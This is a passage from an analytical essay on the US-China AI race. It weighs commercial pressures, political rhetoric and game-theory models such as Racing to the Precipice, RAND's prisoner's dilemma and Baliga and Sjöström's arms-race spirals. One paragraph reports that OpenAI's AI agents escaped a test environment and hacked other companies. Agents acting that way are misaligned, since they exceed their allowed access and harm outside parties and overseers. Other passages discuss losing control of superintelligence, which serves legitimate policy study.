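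Companies compete for staff, chips and money as well as customers. Ferguson puts the number of elite engineers in the hundreds. He notes that the US government's centre for AI standards has a budget of $10 million, which is less than a top lab may pay one senior researcher. Few factories can make the best chips. The labs also sell access to their models at prices he calls "absurdly low" for the computing power the models use, a common way to win customers before a competitor does.

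The Washington Examiner cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $700 billion for American companies' spending on data centres in 2025 and 2026 combined. Ferguson considers what would happen if Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle spent between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over the next five years. A 10% return on $9 trillion would be $900 billion of profit a year after energy and depreciation, which he estimates would require $2.7 trillion in annual revenue. He expects the companies to borrow a growing share of the money. A company with that much debt needs paying customers soon, and the most obvious way to get them is to build a better model.

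Leads are short, too. Anthropic disclosed Mythos on April 7, 2026, and by June 2 Ferguson thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already have matched it. Anthropic expected open-source and foreign models to catch up within six to 18 months. Competition extended even to safety measures. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations early access to Mythos so that they could repair their software. OpenAI was not included, and it immediately proposed an alternative.

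But holding first place for eight weeks falls far short of lasting dominance, so the commercial argument and the stakes argument are hard to reconcile. Someone who believes both has to think, as Aschenbrenner did, that the last few months before superintelligence will matter far more than any earlier ones.

The commercial argument also doesn't show that the companies would spend as much if nobody believed in a finish line. Investors might put up $9 trillion for a share of the last great invention, but much less for a business in which five firms sell similar products and undercut each other. Talk of a race to AGI could therefore speed up the companies by attracting more investment, even if talk about China had no effect on them.

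### Talk that follows events

Defenders of the race frame also reverse the critics' account of cause and effect, arguing that people start to speak of a race after they have seen somebody make an advance. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. That autumn Senator Ted Cruz opened a hearing by warning against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia. More such talk followed the releases of ChatGPT in 2022 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

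DeepSeek's release of R1 is a good example of an event whose effect did not come from a politician's speech. DeepSeek had reportedly trained the model for under $6 million, and on January 27, 2025, a week after its release, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value. Dodge and Hochberg call this the largest one-day loss in the history of the American stock market. But people interpreted the event differently. Investors who sold Nvidia shares because cheap training might reduce the demand for chips expected a slower scramble for hardware, while David Sacks took the same model as proof of a close race. Which interpretation officials choose can still affect what happens next.

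Aschenbrenner turned the events-first view into a forecast. He expected leaps in AI's abilities, along with exploding revenues and valuations, to wake up the American and Chinese governments. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that his predictions have done better on computing and energy than on politics. He expected Washington to tighten security, but it loosened export controls instead. If Chan is right about Beijing's goals, the leaps had also not pushed China into a state race to AGI by April 2026. If so, critics have to explain why nine years of American talk have not started such a race, and defenders have to explain why ten years of startling events have not done so either.

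The order of events cannot settle the dispute by itself. Cruz spoke after AlphaGo's victory but before China announced its national AI plan in 2017, so either side can cite him as evidence. People may also talk about a race because they correctly see one coming, in which case the talk would come first without causing the race.

It would be more useful to find times when the talk didn't match events. For example, politicians sometimes talk more about China because an election is near, though nothing new has happened in AI. If the talk only reports the race, these increases shouldn't affect chip orders or Chinese budgets. If it helps to drive the race, some of those orders or budgets should rise above their earlier trend in the following months, by more than new models or rule changes can explain. It would also help to find a technical advance that politicians barely noticed. If rivals sped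 up as much after it as they did after a famous advance of similar size, that would suggest that the speeches add little.

Both tests work best on quick decisions, such as release dates and chip orders. A defence budget can take more than a year to change. By then there have been several new models and hundreds of speeches, and almost any of them could have caused the change.

### Speed limits in a real race

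Even if the defenders are right that the competition came first, the way people describe it could still make it faster or more reckless. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that "the competition itself is real", but that politicians use the story of a race to "unlock" other policies, such as overriding state laws and building data centres faster. He thinks each policy should be judged on its own merits. House Republicans have invoked the race to argue for more coal power and for waiving environmental rules at mineral refineries.

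In May 2026 the White House was about to issue an order setting up voluntary federal review of advanced AI models before release, but Trump postponed it at the last moment. According to Ferguson, Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that". On June 2 he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. The contest with China was much the same throughout, so it cannot by itself explain the change. Race talk may explain some of it. But David Sacks had also opposed the order, and he might have prevailed with some other argument.

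Descriptions of how close the race is may matter even more than the word "race". In April 2026 Stanford researchers concluded that China had nearly erased the American lead, with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model. The same month, a witness told Congress that people generally put China about seven months behind. A benchmark score and a delay in months measure different things, but an official who hears only the benchmark score may conclude that the country has no time to wait for anything. Aschenbrenner wanted America to have a lead so that it could use some of it for safety, but a government that always believes it is neck and neck will never use any of its lead that way.

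Bessent has described the US lead in AI both as a reason to negotiate with China and as something dangerous to lose. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said it was why Beijing would discuss guardrails at all. By late June he was calling its loss the biggest risk in AI.

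Defenders of this view can fairly answer that complacency is dangerous too, because a government that overestimates its lead may lose it. That is an argument for measuring the gap carefully, which neither side has reason to oppose. They can also say that talk has only a small effect, since markets decide most of the spending. But much of the safety work may depend on small effects. An extra 30 days hardly matters to a $700 billion building programme, though it may be the only time anyone outside the company has to test a model before its public release.

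## The case that race models misdescribe the players and the payoffs

The claim that a country has no choice but to race is a claim about incentives, which game theorists have tried to model. In their models, two or more rivals choose how fast or how carefully to build AI, and equations determine who wins and how likely a disaster is. Some critics accept that companies and governments are in a hurry, but think these models are wrong about who is choosing and what they stand to gain. If they are right, the competitors could be racing towards something that none of them should want.

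### How rivalry wears down caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the model that many later ones start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of skill, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which ruins every team, however careful it was.

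How far the teams cut their precautions depends partly on their enmity and on how much skill matters. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If skill varies widely, dropping precautions rarely changes who wins, so teams have little reason to do it.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. A team that cuts safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but also a little more likely to cause a disaster if it does. It stops cutting when the two effects cancel out. If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, even their own, they choose a safety level of µ/(en), where µ is the highest possible skill, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If the fraction exceeds 1, they take every precaution. For two teams with full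 enmity and a highest possible skill of 1, the safety level is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, the risk disappears.

Knowing a rival's skill can make disaster more likely. If the two fully hostile teams can see each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Suppose one team leads by 0.2 in skill. The other can overtake it by setting its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, so that its rival would have to give up all precautions just to draw level. The leader still wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster. More openness can reduce the risk when rivals are less hostile. For two teams with an enmity of one half, the formulas give a 56% chance of disaster if each knows only its own skill and 42% if each also knows the other's.

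Politicians who talk about a race often say that the rival is hostile and close behind. In the model, hostility makes everyone less careful, and a narrow lead makes the leader less careful. The model covers only accurate information, but a leader that wrongly thinks its lead has vanished has the same reason to drop its precautions. So even in a real race, the way people describe the rival could make a disaster more likely.

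### When racing is the best choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a prize, A. The other receives B, because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

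If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c from the added risk. If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. If the loss is larger, the game is a stag hunt, where mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. For example, if accelerating would raise a country's chance from 50% to 70%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the loss from added risk is less than a fifth of the gap between the two prizes. The RAND paper's title therefore describes one of its two results.

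In both games, a country does best to race if its rival is racing. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country creates all the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues mention that later work could change this assumption. If two rushed projects are more dangerous than one, which seems likely, a country might do better to hold back even after its rival has started.

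They also tried a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, provided that mutual restraint pays better than mutual racing while they wait. A country that breaks an agreement then loses many rounds of income, whereas it has little future income to lose if AGI is about to arrive. A later RAND model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, which could also make cooperation possible.

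Leaving the danger out of the payoffs makes it easy to get a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by the strength of their rivalry, so a state that slows down for safety loses security. But the formula has no term for a disaster, so slowing down would count as a loss even for a state with no rival. The paper's reason is that defeat by an opponent is an immediate threat, while loss of control lies in the future. Some officials may think this way, but it is an assumption about their priorities, and the dilemma follows from it almost automatically.

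### Divided companies and governments

These models treat each player, whether a company or a state, as a single decision-maker with one set of aims. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set national priorities and that companies follow them. That assumption fits the United States poorly, because American companies set out to build AGI long before the federal government took much interest.

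The political scientist Graham Allison offered two alternatives to modelling a government as a single rational decision-maker in *Essence of Decision*, his 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis. One treats a government's actions as the output of large organisations following routines. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their missile sites much as they did at home and made little effort to hide them from the air, which helped American analysts recognise them in photographs. A single planner who wanted to keep the missiles secret would hardly have built the sites this way.

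In Allison's other alternative, a decision results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and amounts of influence. The outcome may be nobody's first choice. President Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether to bomb the missile sites, blockade Cuba or negotiate. The blockade won partly because the Air Force could not promise that bombing would destroy every missile, and partly because of who supported it.

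AI companies have had similar fights, and during one at OpenAI in November 2023 it would have been hard to say what goal a race model should assign the company. The board, which had a duty to the organisation's charitable mission, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Investors pressed for his return, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. He was back within five days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the employees' letter demanding that the board resign.

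Six months later Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Resignations show that people inside a company disagree, but they can also leave it more united, because the people who stay are more likely to support its plans.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if this became necessary (Nolan, 2026). Their petition is weaker evidence of division within the labs than it looks. Senior executives signed it too. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, gives the number of signatures as 1,324 and lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. Even a perfectly united company in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same request, because it loses by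 slowing down alone and gains if everybody has to slow down.

The US government is harder to treat as one player. Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI while advising a president who later said that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins. Officials who disagree about whether AGI is near will also disagree about how big the prize is and how soon anyone can win it. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, an essay on how governments might respond to AGI, attributes the dispute over export controls to disagreement about how much economic dominance should count in security policy. The weak order on reviewing AI models that Trump signed in June 2026 also looks more like Allison's bargaining than one person's plan, since the White House had prepared a stronger order and David Sacks had opposed that version.

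China is not a single player either. DeepSeek's chief executive wants to build AGI, but the government has not made it a national target. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states as single players but acknowledges that politicians are also players in domestic politics. An American president who faces an election within four years may prefer a policy that helps now, even if it harms the country later.

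Treating a country as one person can also hide ways out of a race. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains about people who say that "we" cannot slow down because China would go ahead. If only China keeps the United States from slowing down, she argues, then China is in an excellent position to make AI safer, because it could propose a mutual slowdown and the Americans would agree. Someone could point this out to Chinese officials, but an American who thinks only about what the United States can do on its own will not think of it.

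But a divided country can still race if some of its factions want speed and the rest are too weak to stop them. To predict what such a country will do, a modeller needs to know who has the final say and what those people would gain or lose. Grace pointed out in a 2023 Time article that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, although it matters a great deal to researchers and investors who hope for fame and money.

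### Racing for the wrong prize

Grace's more general objection is that nobody has shown that going fast benefits even the people doing it. In her 2026 post, she imagines champions playing chess very hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and their effort will win them nothing. She also imagines cities each dragging a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can get one. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't tell which by watching its neighbours haul theirs in.

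It matters whether the rivals have real race incentives or only believe they do, because people cite the race to justify risking other people's lives and to dismiss attempts at agreement as hopeless. Grace argues that both arguments require the incentives to be real. If the rivals are merely mistaken about the prize, someone might be able to persuade them to stop.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the prize is much smaller than politicians suppose. Military AI has no endpoint comparable to the Moon landing in the space race. A country that pulled ahead could make its victory last only by conquering its rival, wrecking the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with destruction. They think a government with such a plan should say so openly.

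They also think knowledge spreads too quickly for a lead to last. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and of training their own models on the output.

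If followers catch up this easily, the gap between A and B in the RAND model shrinks, and so does the reason to race. But four months is so short that DeepSeek may have been working on a similar method before o1 came out. Some technologies also stay secret for decades, as Arbel and Tokson acknowledge. Stealth aircraft and the machines that make the best chips depend on manufacturing skill that is hard to copy. AI companies need those chips, so the leader may keep its hardware advantage even after followers have caught up on ideas.

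The more serious exception is an AI system that improves itself, because even a small lead might then grow rapidly. Arbel and Tokson expect returns to diminish and limits on hardware and electricity to slow progress, so followers catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. Aschenbrenner expected the reverse, and his case for racing depends on it. Leaks from today's models cannot show who is right, because they happened while people were still doing much of the research.

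Even a huge lead in AI might not let one country control another. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. He adds that an AI system might be able to wreck civilisation without being reliable enough to give one country power over the rest. In that case, countries could be taking a very large risk for a fairly small prize.

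Corin Katzke, also of Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman of Oxford take the opposite approach and grant the racers their prize. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are well informed and want above all to survive. On these assumptions, they argue, a race is extremely dangerous. A rival that sees such a weapon coming has a strong reason to attack the data centres before the work is finished. An American project could avoid this danger in three ways, and each has a drawback:

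- The rival might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the buildings, electricity and people it would need.
- The rival might expect to win the race itself, but only if the race is so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

Winning the race could also leave most Americans worse off. A system that could defeat the Chinese military could do terrible damage if Americans lost control of it. To surpass every other country's AI, it would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if they could control it perfectly, the few people in charge of it could use it to overpower the rest of the country, including the elected government.

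Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, their name for the stag hunt. Their conclusion depends on governments wanting safety more than dominance. Dodge and Hochberg would reject that assumption because they think the United States and China want incompatible world orders. A government that wants to dominate may build even if it is sure its rival will not.

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a government that only wants to survive still builds superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would be as bad for Americans as losing control of their own. It builds because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk. If it put China's chance of building one in that case at 5%, it would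 hold back. Talk of a Chinese race to superintelligence raises the US estimate of that chance.

### How much danger is too much

A philosophy teacher's 2026 essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely a disaster must be before restraint makes sense. If its rival holds back, a country that builds superintelligence suffers a disaster of harm D with probability q, and otherwise gains W, the value of winning. Building is worthwhile only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, or q is less than W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does.

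The harm from losing to the rival does not appear in this formula, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. Although arguments for racing often emphasize how terrible a Chinese victory would be, that harm drops out only if a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. In the RAND model, somebody gets AGI even when both countries are careful, so each still has to worry about coming second. Two people could therefore agree about the danger of AI and about China's intentions but disagree about racing, because one assumes a pause would end the race and the other assumes it would only slow it.

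The same difficulty affects the moratorium proposed by Roussel and colleagues. In the model, two states choose to pause, which removes the risk, or to race, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. If both pause, someone still wins, but safely. Winning safely is worth 1, and in the harshest version losing is worth 0.

If the two states are level and small differences in capability matter a lot, the formulas make a mutual pause stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Mutual racing also remains stable until that ratio reaches about 8.9. Between these two thresholds, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so, and above 8.9 it should pause even if its rival races. A smaller advantage for the winner or more uncertainty about who would win lowers both thresholds. When one state is far ahead, it may do best to pause while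 its rival races, because it will probably win anyway.

Human extinction is surely more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, so restraint looks easy to justify. The 15% figure is less certain, because Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which AI researchers gave very different estimates, some of them for other kinds of bad outcome. Reducing the risk to 1% raises the lower threshold only to about 3.8, but this is partly because a state that takes a small risk in the model gains only a little speed. A government that thinks it can go much faster at almost no risk would get a different answer.

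The paper also argues that governments increasingly see the danger. Much of its evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including Biden's executive order on AI and an international declaration signed at Bletchley Park in England. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the evidence is little help in judging the US government's current view.

Slowing down can make sense even if the rival doesn't. Grace gives an example in a spreadsheet accompanying her 2022 essay. The rival puts everything into speed, and AI is fairly safe, with a 7% chance of catastrophe if nobody solves the problem of controlling it. Each side's safety research is half as useful to the other side as to itself. The rival's opponent does best by working only on safety and giving up any chance of winning, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than beating it. Grace says the model probably isn't very good, but it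 shows how one assumption about sharing research can reverse the usual advice.

The payoffs can also differ between an individual and a country. A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* noted that, for an individual, building superintelligence quickly might mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The essay's author replied that the heads of AI companies may well consider this, but that most government officials do not. A chief executive who considers it could accept a risk that would be foolish for the country.

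Events can also change the payoffs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, no company would stop first. For a time at least, carrying on had become worse for OpenAI than stopping, though the pause doesn't show that it would have gained by slowing down before the breach.

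### What the modellers can answer

Modellers can reply that their results depend on certain assumptions, and that anyone who disputes an assumption can change it and see what follows. Abraham and colleagues list eleven changes that later researchers could make, including different payoffs for the two countries, disagreement about the risks and more than two players. A politician who only says that America must win gives listeners no such assumptions to check.

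Two models can also disagree because they make different assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both firms face a risk of disaster. The firms care only about profit, which a disaster would end. Both race when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable outcomes, and at high risk racing at full speed is no longer stable.

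Even purely selfish firms can therefore have a reason to slow down. If racing raises both firms' annual profit growth by five percentage points, they do better by keeping pace with safety research once racing brings a risk of disaster above roughly 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that knowing more about rivals could raise the danger. The results differ largely because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other and adjust.

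Treating the players as unitary actors also has a good defence, at least for companies. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that competition makes firms behave as if they were maximising profit, whatever their managers are thinking, because those that do otherwise tend to fail. OpenAI's crisis in 2023 is an example of this pressure. The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not keep the company together without him because a competitor was ready to hire the staff, and those job offers did much to end the division within a week.

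Competition disciplines governments less than it disciplines companies. A company that loses its staff and customers may be gone within a year, while the United States and China could misjudge AI for a decade and still exist. But competition doesn't make companies serve their own long-term interests either, because customers reward a better model today and can't reward a company for preventing a disaster in 2030. A company under pressure from rivals may act with a single purpose and still be wrong about what it stands to gain.

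Uncertainty about the payoffs is a bigger problem for race models than division among the players. If one faction controls a country's AI policy, the RAND comparison still works, using that faction's gains and losses instead of the nation's. But a different estimate of the danger or the prize can change the game from one in which racing is always best to one in which racing is best only if the rival races. Division matters more when governments try to make an agreement. A president cannot fully bind a successor, so a rival may doubt an American promise even if it believes the president who made it.

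The uncertainty is a problem for critics of racing too. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the philosophy teacher's formula makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Critics can't rule that out by calling the race a Trojan horse, though the existence of a rival isn't enough to show that racing is necessary. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, told the US military to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. In the RAND model, the choice between racing and restraint depends on that comparison, and nobody has reliable figures for either danger.

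## When expecting a race is enough to start one

A government's beliefs about its rival can start a race only if it would have acted differently with different beliefs. That depends on the payoffs, and an example with invented numbers shows the exact condition.

### Three sets of payoffs

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. The table shows the payoffs for one country, and its rival faces the same ones.

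| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let q be the probability this country assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back yields 4q on average. Racing yields 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Holding back is therefore better only if 4q is greater than q + 2, so q must be above 2/3.

A government that puts the chance of the other holding back at 75% should hold back, and one that puts it at 60% should race, even if they agree about everything else. If both governments say 60%, both race, and each sees its fear confirmed, as the depositors do in Merton's bank run. Each gets 2, when both would have got 4 by holding back.

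Now raise the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

Racing now yields 3q + 2, which is more than 4q for every possible q. Someone who predicts a race here will be right, but the prediction won't have caused it.

Finally, suppose the lone racer's payoff is 3 again, but two rushed projects would probably end in disaster. Each country then gets 0 if both race, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 1, because it avoids adding to the danger.

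| Restraint always pays | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 0 |

The payoff is 3q + 1 for holding back and 3q for racing, so holding back is better by 1 whatever the rival does. A government that races with these payoffs has misjudged what it stands to gain. Grace suspects real competitors of the same mistake.

Katzke and Futerman treat the AI race as an assurance game, while *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. For Roussel and colleagues, restraint is always the better choice if a catastrophe would be bad enough. The claim that talk of a race can start one by changing what rivals expect of each other can be true only in the assurance game, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

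### Changing the odds or changing the prize

Race talk can affect the decision in two ways. "China is racing" is a claim about the rival and lowers q. "Whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins" is a claim about the payoffs and makes winning look more valuable, or coming second look worse.

Claims about the prize can change how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. In the assurance game, raising the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 3.5 raises this threshold from 67% to 80%. If that payoff exceeds 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If it stays at 3 but the payoff for being left behind is −4 instead of 0, the threshold is 86%. Warnings about AI's dangers can lower the threshold, which falls to 50% if people come to think that mutual racing is worth only 1.

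How to talk a government out of racing depends on why it would race. If officials race only because they think China is racing, good evidence that it isn't may stop them. If they think the prize is large enough to make the game a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence won't help, because they would race even if they knew China wasn't. Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress that AGI is not Beijing's goal addresses whether China is racing, but not how much winning would be worth.

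Talk can also have no visible effect for years and then a large one. A speech that lowers q from 95% to 80% doesn't change the best choice, but one that lowers q from 70% to 65% reverses it.

### How a small fear spreads

In these examples, each country knows what the other stands to gain. Real governments have to guess, and *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that guessing can be enough to make a race certain, even if nobody mentions one.

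In one model of an arms race, two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. The cost of building differs between countries, and each country knows only its own. This cost can be political or moral as well as financial. A country that builds alone makes a small gain, and a country that fails to build when its rival does suffers a large loss. If a country's cost is smaller than the gain from building alone, it always builds. Any other country would prefer that neither side built, but would build if it were sure its rival would.

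Suppose a country's cost of building is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the gain from building alone is 0.1, and the loss from being left behind is 20. Only the 1% of possible rivals with costs below 0.1 will build whatever they expect the other country to do. But a 1% chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 0.2, and building might also bring the small gain, so a country whose cost is below about 0.3 will build too, which raises the share to 3%. A country that expects this will build if its cost is below about 0.7, which raises the share to 7%. Further rounds of the same reasoning raise it to 15%, 31%, 62% and then 100%, all before either country has built anything.

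The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of spiral in 1960. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

The spiral leads every country to build if Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" holds. For every possible cost of building, the loss from being left behind, multiplied by the chance that a rival's cost is no higher, must be at least as large as that cost. The condition fails when few countries have low costs. Suppose 1% of countries still always build, but the other 99% have costs spread evenly between 1 and 10. A 1% risk of being left behind justifies a cost of only about 0.3, so none of the others needs to build. A race is still possible if both sides expect one, but it is no longer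 inevitable.

Race talk could do harm in this last case. If it persuaded each government that 5% of possible rivals always build, rather than 1%, the risk would justify building at a cost of up to about 1.1. Countries with costs just above 1 would build, which would give others a reason to follow, and the spiral would again reach everyone. But with costs spread evenly from 0, a race was already certain at 1%, so raising the figure to 5% would change nothing.

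Jervis thought that such spirals happen partly because leaders don't understand them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, leaders understand the spiral perfectly and race anyway, so explaining the security dilemma to officials in Washington and Beijing may not be enough. But the spiral requires mistrust on both sides. If everyone knew one country's cost of racing, the spiral could not start, and the two countries could very probably avoid a race.

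### Talk that prevents a race

Baliga and Sjöström then let the two countries talk before they choose. This is "cheap talk", meaning that it doesn't bind either country or directly affect its payoffs. An arms treaty that no court can enforce also counts as cheap talk.

Countries' statements can carry information because countries differ in how badly they need to know what a rival will do. This is possible even though every country wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, and so seems to have a reason to sound peaceful.

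Countries with the lowest costs of arming are nearly certain to build weapons and mainly want to catch the rival unarmed, so they call themselves doves. Countries with high costs also call themselves doves, but they mean it, and they hold back if the rival says the same. Those in between care most about matching the rival, and they call themselves hawks. Both countries build if only one calls itself a hawk, but neither builds if both do, because each has revealed that it would rather match its rival than arm regardless.

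Removing the self-declared hawks from the group that calls itself peaceful leaves a gap in the range of costs. Fear spreads from each country to others with slightly higher costs, so it stops at the gap.

If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and 1% of countries always build, then by the formulas the chance that both countries build is about 21%, down from 100% without talk. Neither builds in about 68% of cases. In the remaining 11% or so, only one country builds, usually against a rival that believed its promises. If only one country in 10,000 always builds, the chance that both build falls to about 2%.

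Baliga and Sjöström point to Hitler, a false dove who signed a naval agreement in 1935 limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's without intending to keep it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" but later reached successful arms agreements with it.

Aggressive language need not produce aggressive behaviour. If Washington and Beijing both say they intend to win, each may be showing that it cares about what the other does. A government that stayed silent for fear of starting a race would also give up the chance to reassure its rival. The effect of the words depends on how the listener interprets them, and critics of the race frame usually assume that the listener will take them as a threat.

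But the model does not predict that talk will work. The two countries can always ignore each other's statements, in which case the race is as certain as before. They could also settle into a pattern in which both refrain from building only about half the time, even when countries that always build are extremely rare. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, found that in many situations countries fail to cooperate even when they can communicate first.

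### A third party who wants trouble

Baliga and Sjöström noted that real countries contain extremists who may not want tensions to fall. Their later paper, *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), adds such a person to the model. He lives in one of the two countries and knows how aggressive its leader is, but the rival's leader doesn't. He wants his own country to be hawkish and the rival to be peaceful, and everybody knows this. He can only make a public statement. One of the paper's examples is the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

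The speaker has no reason to make a statement if his own leader is certain to be hawkish or certain to be peaceful, because it would only provoke the rival. He speaks when his leader is wavering and would hold back if things stayed calm but turn hawkish if the rival seemed likely to. The rival's leader understands this, so he takes the statement as a sign of trouble and becomes hawkish unless he is a committed dove. Expecting this, the wavering leader becomes hawkish too. Both leaders predict each other's response correctly, even though the statement itself doesn't change what either stands to gain or lose.

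In a numerical example, costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 10. A country gains 2, before costs, if it alone is hawkish, and loses 6 if only its rival is. Without the extremist, each country is hawkish a third of the time, and both are hawkish in 11% of cases. With the extremist, both are hawkish in about 18% of cases, although he speaks only about a tenth of the time.

The extremist also does harm by staying silent. The rival then learns that the leader is not a waverer, and most waverers would have been peaceful without the extremist's influence. The other types of leader are more hawkish on average, so the rival becomes slightly more hawkish too. Every type of leader on both sides ends up worse off, including the hawks the extremist agrees with.

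The two leaders might try to ignore the provocateur, but the leader who proposes this could be setting a trap. A leader who lets a provocation pass may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström cite Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he failed to deal effectively with the hostage crisis in Iran. In their model, leaders have no peaceful response to a provocation if looking tough is popular enough.

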